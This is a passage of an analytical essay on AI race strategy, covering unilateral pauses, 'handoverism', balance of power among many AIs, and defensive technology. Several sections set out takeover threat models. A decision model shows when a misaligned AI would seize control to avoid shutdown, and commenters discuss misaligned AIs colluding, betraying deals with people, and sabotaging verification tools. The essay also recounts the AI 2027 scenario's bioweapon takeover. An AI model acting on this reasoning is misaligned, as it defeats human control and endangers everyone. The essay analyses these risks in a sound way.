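Each set of comparisons assumes something the other leaves out. In three of Alexander's cases, the better side's success is not dangerous in itself. A Ukrainian victory, for example, would not threaten to kill all Ukrainians. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but they have no goals, and a country can own them for decades without using them. If a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, the company is a source of danger as well as a defence against danger from others. Pace's examples include the danger from the company itself.

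Pace's first two examples also include a government strong enough to stop both groups. If such a government exists and is willing to act, it should stop them both, and Alexander would agree, because that is Plan A. Alexander's comparisons describe a world in which nobody can stop the worse side. An employee deciding whether to resign doesn't know which of these worlds she is in, and her resignation may make governments slightly more willing to act.

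The comparisons don't settle how much safer the careful company's AI would be than a rival's, or whether the race can still be stopped. If the careful company has a 40 per cent chance of causing extinction and its rival has a 45 per cent chance, a lead is worth little, and even a small chance of stopping both companies is worth more. If the chances are 5 and 45 per cent, Alexander's position is much stronger.

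### What a race does to safety

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability equal to the team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

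A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, as long as the winner is safe, while a team with an *e* of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

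*s* = *μ* / (*ne*),

or 1 if that is larger than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce precautions. A larger *μ* increases them, because skill then matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. Suppose that the leader chooses *s*. The second team can win only by taking precautions lower than *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team holds back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can safely choose

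*s* = Δ / *e*,

again with a maximum of 1. There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), up to the same maximum. The average risk of disaster in a few examples is as follows.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
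| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and two teams that know they are level will each cut precautions to get ahead. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but whether full or partial knowledge is worse varies. Adding a team can also reduce the risk slightly. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is low (0.1) and *μ* = 1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 39.4 to 37.5 per cent, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

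AI companies publish test results and sell their models, so they know a good deal about one another, and the full-knowledge case fits them best. In that case the leader takes exactly as much precaution as its lead allows, which is very close to Alexander's idea of working on safety until the last possible moment.

We can also use the model to express both sides of his dispute with Buterin. As an invented example, suppose three laboratories have capabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.5.

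| What happens | Leader's advantage | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The leader stops alone and the others race | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| The top two act as one team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| All three race and regard one another as threats | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |

The second row represents Alexander's fear about SURA, and the third his hope for a pause among careful companies. The fourth represents Buterin's objection that Plan C turns its followers into enemies. So whether a lead makes the world safer depends on how a company gets it. If a company doubles its advantage but also doubles everyone's enmity, the level of precaution stays the same.

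The model leaves out governments and the option to pause, which both matter to this dispute, so it cannot represent the awareness that SURA is supposed to raise. In the model, all the teams also want to win by the same standards, and full precautions guarantee safety. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky would say that no company yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence, whatever precautions it takes, in which case the leader's advantage does not make the outcome safer.

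The length of the lead is also a problem for Plan C. Bostrom's paper on timing gives an example in which the risk falls by a tenth each year. At that rate, a six-month lead would reduce a 50 per cent risk only to about 47 per cent. Plan C therefore needs safety research to speed up greatly once the dangerous system exists. If the risk halved every three months, the same lead would reduce it to 12.5 per cent. Bostrom thinks some acceleration is likely, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

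In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the belief that a powerful country serves its own interests by racing to build AGI before its competitors. They argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely, and would leave safety researchers less able to do useful work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits at much less risk. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

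Alexander can accept most of this, since he also prefers restraint that everyone joins. The doubt that the winner of the race could control the losers is more awkward for him. It makes Plan C less likely to produce a tyrant, but also less likely to stop the careless companies that made the plan seem necessary.

### A pause that can be called off

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. It moves the staff to alignment and to improving its products instead of dismissing them. If the other companies do not follow, it resumes training.

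A company that acts alone can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. It can then adapt the definition with other companies and governments as they join.

Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. A company that promised "we will pause if the others do" would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence. The promise may therefore not lead to a pause, even if it seems easier to obtain than an agreement to pause first. This is a good point, but it also applies to Irving's plan, because a company that pauses first must later judge whether its rivals have responded before it resumes training.

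A trial pause uses up part of the leader's lead, but it is worthwhile if others are likely enough to join. Suppose a laboratory pauses for two months, and success would produce a joint pause of twelve months. If all months are equally useful for safety research, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in seven. Alexander might say that a month at the end is worth more, because there would be a nearly superintelligent system to study. If a late month is worth three early ones, the chance must be above one in three.

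Irving's proposal is a serious alternative to both SURA and Plan C. It avoids the permanent surrender that Alexander objects to, and unlike Plan C, it tests before the most dangerous moment whether rivals will cooperate. A company would need a lead of more than a few weeks to try it, and with a lead of a year could try it more than once. So a lead can still be useful, and the proposal gives a company that already has one a better way to use part of it.

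### Handoverism

Suppose Plan C works and a company releases a superintelligence that shares human values. Somebody or something must then decide what it does. Critics have begun to say that many people in the AI industry expect the AI itself to decide.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then determine the future of the species. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. The developer did not want people to end up under the permanent rule of a benevolent AI, but saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed and preferred it to everybody dying.

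The evidence about how common this view is remains weak. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes something similar in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he adapted from a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry do not agree the outcome would be good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball urged his audience to reject that intuition.

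Several prominent people deny supporting a handover to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea after Axios reported that executives at other companies were criticising it as common inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams does not believe the denial, and infers support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz also notes that the criticism often comes from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

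Mowshowitz's own charge, which does not depend on anyone's secret wishes, is that the companies know people do not want a handover but have no better idea of what to do with a superintelligence. He argues that "The Plan is No Plan". The computer scientist Boaz Barak has offered an alternative in which people use AI systems to monitor other AIs and keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz admires the effort but points out that the plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one. (Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.) In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that strong forces would push towards a handover whatever anyone intended. The only less bad plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

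This objection applies to Plan C because the plan's fourth step specifies when to release the AI but not who will control it. If the company keeps control, a few people will have the unchallengeable power that pluralists reject. If the AI takes control, humanity will have lost it, though the AI may rule kindly. If neither does, the AI's owners must quickly share control with others while less careful companies are about to finish their own systems. Takeover risk covers only misaligned AIs, so it could be zero in the second case even though people would no longer govern themselves.

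### Is Plan C a pivotal act?

Plan C resembles the pivotal act more closely on some criteria than on others. In both, a small group uses an advanced AI to get the world through the most dangerous period.

Plan C involves more actors than a pivotal act but fewer than Critch's pivotal process. Alexander wants several companies to pause together, whereas a single laboratory could carry out a pivotal act such as melting the world's GPUs. But the companies choose one another, while Critch's process involves many kinds of institution in many countries. Plan C moves closer to a pivotal act as the number of careful companies shrinks, and in Buterin's limiting case only one company pauses.

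The pause violates nobody's rights, because a company may stop its own research. The race before it exposes everyone to a risk they have not consented to, as does all frontier development if it is as dangerous as Alexander fears. If the AI disabled competitors' projects after its release, it would override governments and owners just as a pivotal act would.

The first three steps are much easier to correct than a pivotal act, but the fourth is not. A company can end a pause in a day, and an employee who stayed to help can still resign, but it may be impossible to take back a released superintelligence.

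**Reliance on an aligned AI.** Under Plan C, the companies would have to solve a harder problem than MIRI once set itself. MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI" needed to be safe for only a few tasks. In Buterin's summary, the companies align one AI with human values as far as they can and then release it. They would have to do this before their lead ran out. They could make the problem easier by releasing a more limited system, but it might not protect anyone from the next company's AI.

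The first three steps of Plan C are thus not a pivotal act. The fourth is one if the AI stops the remaining companies from finishing their own systems. Alexander's plan seems to require this if a single misaligned superintelligence is enough to destroy humanity, because the careless companies would otherwise release their systems a few weeks or months later. The AI could safely let them do so only if an aligned superintelligence with a short head start could protect people from hostile ones nearly as strong as itself.

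## Would a balance of power among many AIs hold?

An aligned superintelligence would not need to stop every competitor if the competitors' AIs held one another in check. Buterin uses "polytheistic AI" to mean a world with many strong AIs under many owners, none far ahead of the rest. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an AI for every country, and possibly one for every company and every person.

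A balance of power among many AIs appeals to people who reason from history, because states have repeatedly joined forces against a state that was becoming too strong. Buterin agrees that any political theory based on human history before superintelligence would favor many AIs over one. But he doubts the balance would last, and adds that people might end up as pets even if it did.

### What rivals would change

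The effect of rivals depends on what a misaligned AI stands to gain and lose by attacking. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice for a single AI that earns a reward *r* in every period it stays on. A reward that comes one period later is worth only *γ* times as much to it. In each period, people shut it down with probability *p*. It can instead seize control at a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can ever shut it down. Seizing control pays when

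*γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C* > *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, the left side is 99*r* − *C* and the right side is about 50*r*. The AI therefore seizes control unless *C*, the reward it loses by making the attempt, is more than about 49 periods' reward.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, but people who expect a balance of power to hold dispute this. To represent their view in the model, suppose that the attempt itself doesn't reduce the AI's reward, but that an AI whose attempt fails gets no further reward. With the same figures, the AI can expect to gain from attacking only if its chance of success is above 51 per cent. Rivals who reduced that chance to 40 per cent would deter the AI without having to fight it.

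If the chance of a shutdown were only 0.1 per cent per period, the AI would not attack unless it were at least 92 per cent sure of winning. An AI that expects people to leave it running is therefore much easier to deter than one that expects them to switch it off. This makes it harder to combine a balance of power with strict human control.

The calculation also assumes that the rivals would resist, but Saklakov notes that two misaligned AIs might either compete with each other or cooperate against humans.

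### The effort Ethereum needed

Buterin has tried to keep power divided in practice. The computers that run Ethereum use programs called clients, which separate teams write to the same specification. If most of the network relies on one client, a bug in that client can disrupt the whole network, so the Ethereum community tries to keep every client's share below half. It also tries to limit large pools that combine many people's currency to help run the network, and to spread the computers across more countries.

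Ethereum's efforts to keep any one client program from dominating have partly worked. The share of the largest, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin attributes the fall to deliberate, coordinated effort and not to the market. He describes Ethereum as an attempt at an old libertarian dream, a market society in which social pressure prevents monopolies in place of an antitrust regulator. Since keeping a few programs in balance took constant work, he fears that polytheistic AI, a balance of power among many AIs, is "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He also notes that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

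Prysm's share was also easy to reduce. The clients do the same job, so an operator who switches gives up little, and even Prysm's remaining users are safer when fewer people share its bugs. A company that switched to the second-best AI, by contrast, would put itself at a disadvantage. Prysm could not improve itself or resist the people trying to reduce its share. Buterin expects a balance among superintelligences that act independently of humans to be less stable, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead very quickly. He sees nothing that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than people.

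Where social pressure was too weak, governments could pass laws, such as a limit on how much computing power any one developer may use. But a limit that applied to developers in every country would again need an enforcer stronger than all of them.

### How a small lead could grow

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains the instability in terms of growth. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If they grow faster than exponentially, an AI slightly ahead gets further ahead. The "step function" he called the worst case is the extreme version of this.

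He gave no equations, but a simple example illustrates the point. Let *x* be an AI's capability, with time in arbitrary units. Exponential growth means that d*x*/d*t* = *x*. If one AI starts at 1.1 and another at 1, both multiply by the same factor in any given period, so the leader is always 1.1 times as capable. Now suppose that more capable AIs are also better at improving themselves, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*². An AI that starts at *x*<sub>0</sub> then reaches

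*x*(*t*) = *x*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *x*<sub>0</sub>*t*).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.17 | 5 | 1.83 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

The leader's formula reaches infinity at about *t* = 0.91. Real AIs would run short of chips and electricity long before that, so the equation can only represent a burst of growth before those limits apply.

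The follower reaches every level 0.09 time units after the leader, but the leader advances much further in that interval at the end than at the start. A four-month lead may therefore matter very little in one year but give an overwhelming advantage in another.

A balance of power can survive some inequality, because the weaker parties can combine. Suppose the leader faces four followers instead of one, and that the followers' capabilities add up. The leader becomes stronger than all four together when it is more than four times as capable as each, which happens at about *t* = 0.88. By then, 97 per cent of the time before the formula reaches infinity has passed. As late as *t* = 0.8, the leader is less than twice as capable as any one of them. To stop the leader in time, the four would have to act on a forecast, against a developer that might not yet have done anything wrong.

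Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this. More generally, if d*x*/d*t* = *x*<sup>*a*</sup>, relative leads grow when *a* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. *a* would be below 1 if new ideas became harder to find faster than AIs became better at finding them.

The equations also leave out copying, which helps followers keep up. AI developers hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and train models on the outputs of stronger models. A leader could reduce copying by keeping its best system private and using it only for its own research, and would have the most reason to do so when that system was improving fastest.

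### How close the leaders are now

The most capable AI model currently has only a small lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was next with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

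*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported five weeks later that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. By November, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic topped the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these newer models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The companies' models are therefore close in capability and still well short of superintelligence.

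Users barely notice the differences between the leading companies' best models. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, reported that in March the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in chess-style ratings based on human votes. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between the first and fourth companies means that voters would prefer the first company's answer about 53 per cent of the time.

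Leads have also become shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the top model has changed 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead for longer than seven weeks, because a model's lead ends even when the same company releases the model that replaces it.

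The gaps are wider outside the leading American companies. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, or 8 points on the index, up from about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills in a contest between AIs. Epoch AI also calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as 14. All these figures cover models that outsiders can test, but companies also have unreleased models, so the true gaps are probably larger.

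People disagree about whether gaps of this size would be safe during a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over within a few years. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) thinks that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff and at least one of them had an aligned AI. The leading companies seem to be that close today, but the best open-weight and Chinese models do not. Kokotajlo also expects that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months, which could leave the company with the aligned AI too far behind.

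Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, answered him in the comments on the post. He argued that a takeover would take years, as would building large-scale physical infrastructure, so a six-month delay seemed acceptable to him. He saw this as a reason not to merge all AGI work into one project, since people could be safer even if only one of several laboratories solved alignment.

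Their disagreement is partly about which kind of power matters. A six-month lead might be decisive in hacking or AI research, where a better idea can take effect immediately, but it matters less in building factories or power stations. Data on present leads cannot settle the question, because AI does not yet do most of the work of improving AI, though there are signs that it is moving in that direction. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month, but this does not measure how much faster research is going.

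### When more developers make people safer

If leads do stay small, having more developers means more chances to build both good and bad systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each build a superintelligence and that each system has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned.

| What it takes to cause a disaster | Failures are independent | All five systems fail or succeed together |
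|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system | 67% | 20% |
| At least three misaligned systems | 5.8% | 20% |
| Five misaligned systems, because one good system can protect everyone | 0.03% | 20% |

The 67 per cent is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, and the 0.03 per cent is 0.2<sup>5</sup>. With a single developer, the risk would be 20 per cent in every case. Having five developers more than triples the risk if one bad system is enough, and almost removes it if one good system can protect everyone. The middle row is closer to an ordinary balance of power, in which the stronger side wins.

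Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic. AI safety researcher Abram Demski said in the same discussion that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He added that some AIs already act like others because their training data includes text from those models. A little correlation can remove most of the benefit of having several systems. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all five systems either fail together or not at all, and their failures are otherwise independent, the risk in the last row rises from 0.03 per cent to about 2 per cent.

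Buterin's definition of polytheistic AI refers to owners, but this calculation depends on how different the systems are. A million people who each run a copy of the same downloadable model own a million AIs that may all have the same flaw. The Ethereum community faces a similar problem, which is why it counts different client programs as well as the people who run them. Copying between developers keeps them close in capability, which helps the balance, but it also makes their systems more likely to fail in the same way.

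The benefit also depends on how likely each system is to be aligned. If the chance of misalignment is 90 per cent, as a pessimist like Yudkowsky might suppose, all five systems are misaligned 59 per cent of the time, and at least three are misaligned more than 99 per cent of the time. Competition might also raise the chance of misalignment, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. If hurrying doubles each developer's risk of misalignment from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance that at least three systems are misaligned rises to 32 per cent, worse than the 20 per cent risk from a single careful developer.

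### Can people copy a misaligned AI's strategy?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more general condition for a balance in his 2019 essay "The strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could adopt it and win instead. The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources, including aligned AIs, can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence must also be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it.

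Suppose misaligned AIs control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people divide the other 99 per cent among 99 equal groups. If each group copies the AIs' strategy, the 100 competitors differ only in their goals. On average, each should end up with 1 per cent of the influence over the future, so people together should keep 99 per cent.

This assumption is more hopeful than premise 2, because one misaligned system would gain influence only in proportion to its resources. In the five-developer example, if all had equal resources, misaligned AIs would gain a fifth of the influence on average, whether or not the failures were correlated. But that average could mean either a permanent minority share or a one-in-five chance of taking everything, so the assumption does not rule out a takeover even if it is true.

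Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true, and he discussed several ways it could fail. The most basic is that alignment may be too hard. A misaligned AI can use all its abilities for its own ends, but people can match it only with AIs that are equally capable and do what people want. If aligned AIs are slower or weaker, people cannot carry out the strategy they are trying to copy.

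People also have weaknesses that an AI may not share. An AI could persuade them to want something different while its own goals stayed fixed. They need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, so it could attack them in ways that would not hurt a machine. The contest may also not be zero-sum. An AI that cares little about damage can threaten people who care a great deal about it, and they would gain little by making the same threat in return.

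A pandemic combines several of these problems. If a misaligned AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources releases a deadly virus, people cannot defend themselves by releasing another. They need a different strategy, using vaccines, filters and protective equipment, which may cost far more than the attack did. Whether they have enough resources depends on how much defence costs compared with attack.

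The assumption also requires people to have most of the resources when the contest begins and to notice that it has begun. If growth is faster than exponential, a misaligned AI that starts out more capable than its rivals could increase its share of resources before anyone copies what it is doing.

### Would misaligned AIs divide the world between them?

Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, argued in the discussion below Kokotajlo's post that rivalry between superintelligences would probably not protect people if all of them were misaligned. He thinks they would probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". A war between them would waste resources that each could use, so they could avoid that waste by reaching an agreement, which would also give them everything that people now control.

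Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of the AIs might prefer to make a deal with people. If three AIs conspired to share the world equally, each would get a third. One of them could instead offer to help people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources. Even if the conspiracy were certain to succeed, that AI should prefer the deal as long as the deal had more than about a 42 per cent chance of success. Finnveden agreed that his claim was not certain, but he thought it unlikely that humanity would credibly offer so much.

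Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, thought the deal would be worthless because people without enhanced minds could neither check that a superintelligence meant to keep its promise nor punish it for breaking it. Once people were no longer useful, the AI would betray them and take the remaining 20 per cent. People might ask it for tools that would bind it to the deal, but Ruthenis expected the AI to sabotage them. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because the AI could exploit bugs in proof-checking software or predictable mistakes in how people understand what the proof shows.

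There is a strong objection to trusting an AI after people have helped it remove its rivals. While the rivals remain, people have some bargaining power because they can offer their help to a different AI. They would lose that power by carrying out their side of the deal. They could ask a second AI to check the first, but then they would have to worry that the two were working together.

Misaligned AIs that conspired against humanity would have a similar problem, because the strongest could attack its partners once they had won. If capability grew like d*x*/d*t* = *x*², an AI that was only slightly behind would have good reason to fear this, since its partner could soon be eleven times as capable. This kind of growth would therefore make a conspiracy harder to maintain, just as it makes a balance of power unstable, while slow growth would make both more stable.

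Superintelligences might still be better than people at making agreements that last. They might be able to inspect one another's code, or jointly build a new AI that pursued a mixture of their goals and then hand power to it. This is speculation, but it is hard to rule out for systems much cleverer than humans. Even if they failed to agree, a war between AIs that did not care about humans could kill everyone as a side effect.

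Kokotajlo describes how the balance could end without a conspiracy or a war. The first superintelligences could be misaligned and use their lead to prevent rivals from appearing. They could do this by using political influence to arrange a merger or by driving other companies out of business with better products. To outsiders, this would look like the natural monopolies that Buterin mentions.

K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic about preventing collusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later writing, he argues that people can use many superintelligent systems safely if the systems differ in design, training and knowledge. They should also have separate, limited tasks and few opportunities to communicate or to remember earlier dealings. Some should propose plans while others compete to find faults in them. A conspiracy would then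 need every critic to stay silent, including critics that cannot reliably recognise fellow conspirators and have nothing to gain from protecting them.

Drexler's proposal answers part of Finnveden's argument by showing that misaligned systems would not automatically be able to collude. It also reduces correlated failures by making the systems different. But his conditions are easiest to impose when one organisation controls all the systems. In a polytheistic world, thousands of owners would want their AIs to remember customers, negotiate with other AIs and make long-term agreements. Much of the AIs' usefulness would come from these activities, which would also give them the contact they needed to conspire. Owners who restricted their AIs would lose business to those who did not, so imposing Drexler's conditions would probably require rules that applied to all owners.

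### Harm without a conspiracy

Aligned AIs could also damage the world together without any of them intending it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example set in San Francisco, where three competing AI systems learn to make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand appears high. Each system has done what its owner wanted, but hundreds of people cannot get a meal while tables stand empty in restaurants that are supposedly full.

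The paper reports no new experiments, but it draws on real cases. Studies found that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with one another. Automated trading programs also contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. These systems were far weaker than a superintelligence, and the harm was limited. The pricing result still matters for Drexler's proposal because it means restricting communication may not be enough. If each AI can see how the others respond to its actions, they may still settle into a pattern that benefits them all.

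Recent work on groups of AIs increasingly treats arms races and unstable interactions as risks separate from the misalignment of any one system. Trivedi and colleagues argue that current methods are poorly suited to finding these risks. Developers mostly train and test a model against fixed data and benchmarks, but once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it. A more capable model can make this problem worse, because the more effectively it exploits others, the more incentive they have to change their behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AIs alongside others that adapt, and to design the surrounding institutions together with the AIs.

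People might be too slow to maintain a balance of power among AIs. Use of Ethereum's clients became more evenly spread because people noticed a problem, discussed it and acted on it. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update an AI within days, while organisations need months to change their routines and legislatures may need years. Measures to preserve a balance would therefore have to be in place before an imbalance appeared, and they would have to work whichever AI pulled ahead.

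## Can defensive technology hold against a superintelligence?

If the balance among AIs failed, people might still survive a hostile AI, provided that defence didn't require too many more resources than attack. If people held 99 per cent of the world's resources, as in Christiano's example, they could sustain a defence that required 50 times as many resources as the attack, but not one that required 200 times as many.

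The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack in a given field compared with how hard it is to defend. New technology can change it. For example, castles protected their owners well until cannon could break the walls.

Buterin wants to move the balance towards defence, partly for political reasons. He thinks free societies do best where trade is easy and invasion is hard, as in Switzerland and on islands. Better defence would also weaken the case for a single authority, because nobody needs the power to prevent every attack if attacks do little damage.

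### The four fields of d/acc

d/acc builds on the older idea of differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002: slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. The order can matter a great deal. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the danger from intercontinental missiles depends on whether an effective missile shield comes before or after them. Likewise, a germ that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune.

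d/acc covers four fields.

| Field | Example | How it protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Physical resilience | Starlink, a satellite internet service | It kept Ukraine online during the war with little equipment on the ground |
| Biology | Lamps that give off germ-killing ultraviolet light (UVC) | They disable viruses in the air before people breathe them in |
| Computer security | Formal verification | A computer-checked proof shows that a program does what its specification requires |
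| Information | Community Notes, on the social network X | Users write corrections to misleading posts, and X shows those that people who usually disagree both find helpful |

Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), reports progress on several of these, including growing recognition that healthy indoor air is valuable. It also mentions work on open-source vaccines.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires Buterin's programme but finds gaps in it. Technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that any classification will be imperfect.

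Money is a bigger problem, because safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay. A landlord who installs ultraviolet lamps pays the whole bill, but much of the benefit goes to strangers whom the tenants would otherwise have infected. Nielsen notes that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin agrees that profit-seeking will not produce the right technologies, but does not say how to change the market.

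Nielsen's deepest worry is about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if some do, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world. In a later essay, he adds that some recipes might defeat every possible defence, so the only protection would be never to discover them. He thinks self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop are a plausible example.

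In the later essay, Nielsen also makes a point in favour of defence. He argues that the main issue is how much power a superintelligence confers, which matters more than whether a person or the AI wields it. An obedient system could do enormous harm for a doomsday cult, and alignment would not prevent this. If the cult released a virus, air filters would still help, because they work the same way whoever released it.

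### The attack in *AI 2027*

A superintelligent attacker is the hardest test for d/acc. Buterin discussed this case in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), and Kokotajlo and others replied on LessWrong.

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues had released the *AI 2027* scenario that April. It has two endings. In one, the United States slows down at a critical moment to make sure people can understand its leading AI's reasoning, and the future goes well. In the other, the United States keeps racing China. The leading American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Its AIs win the trust of business and political leaders, and a system called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world.

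In 2030, Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until the remaining humans become too much of an obstacle. It then releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

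In his response, Buterin says he expects superintelligence later, but he does not dispute that it could come this soon or be dangerous by default. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. Yet even in this ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029 and people can upload their minds. He argues that a world with such technology would also have far better defences.

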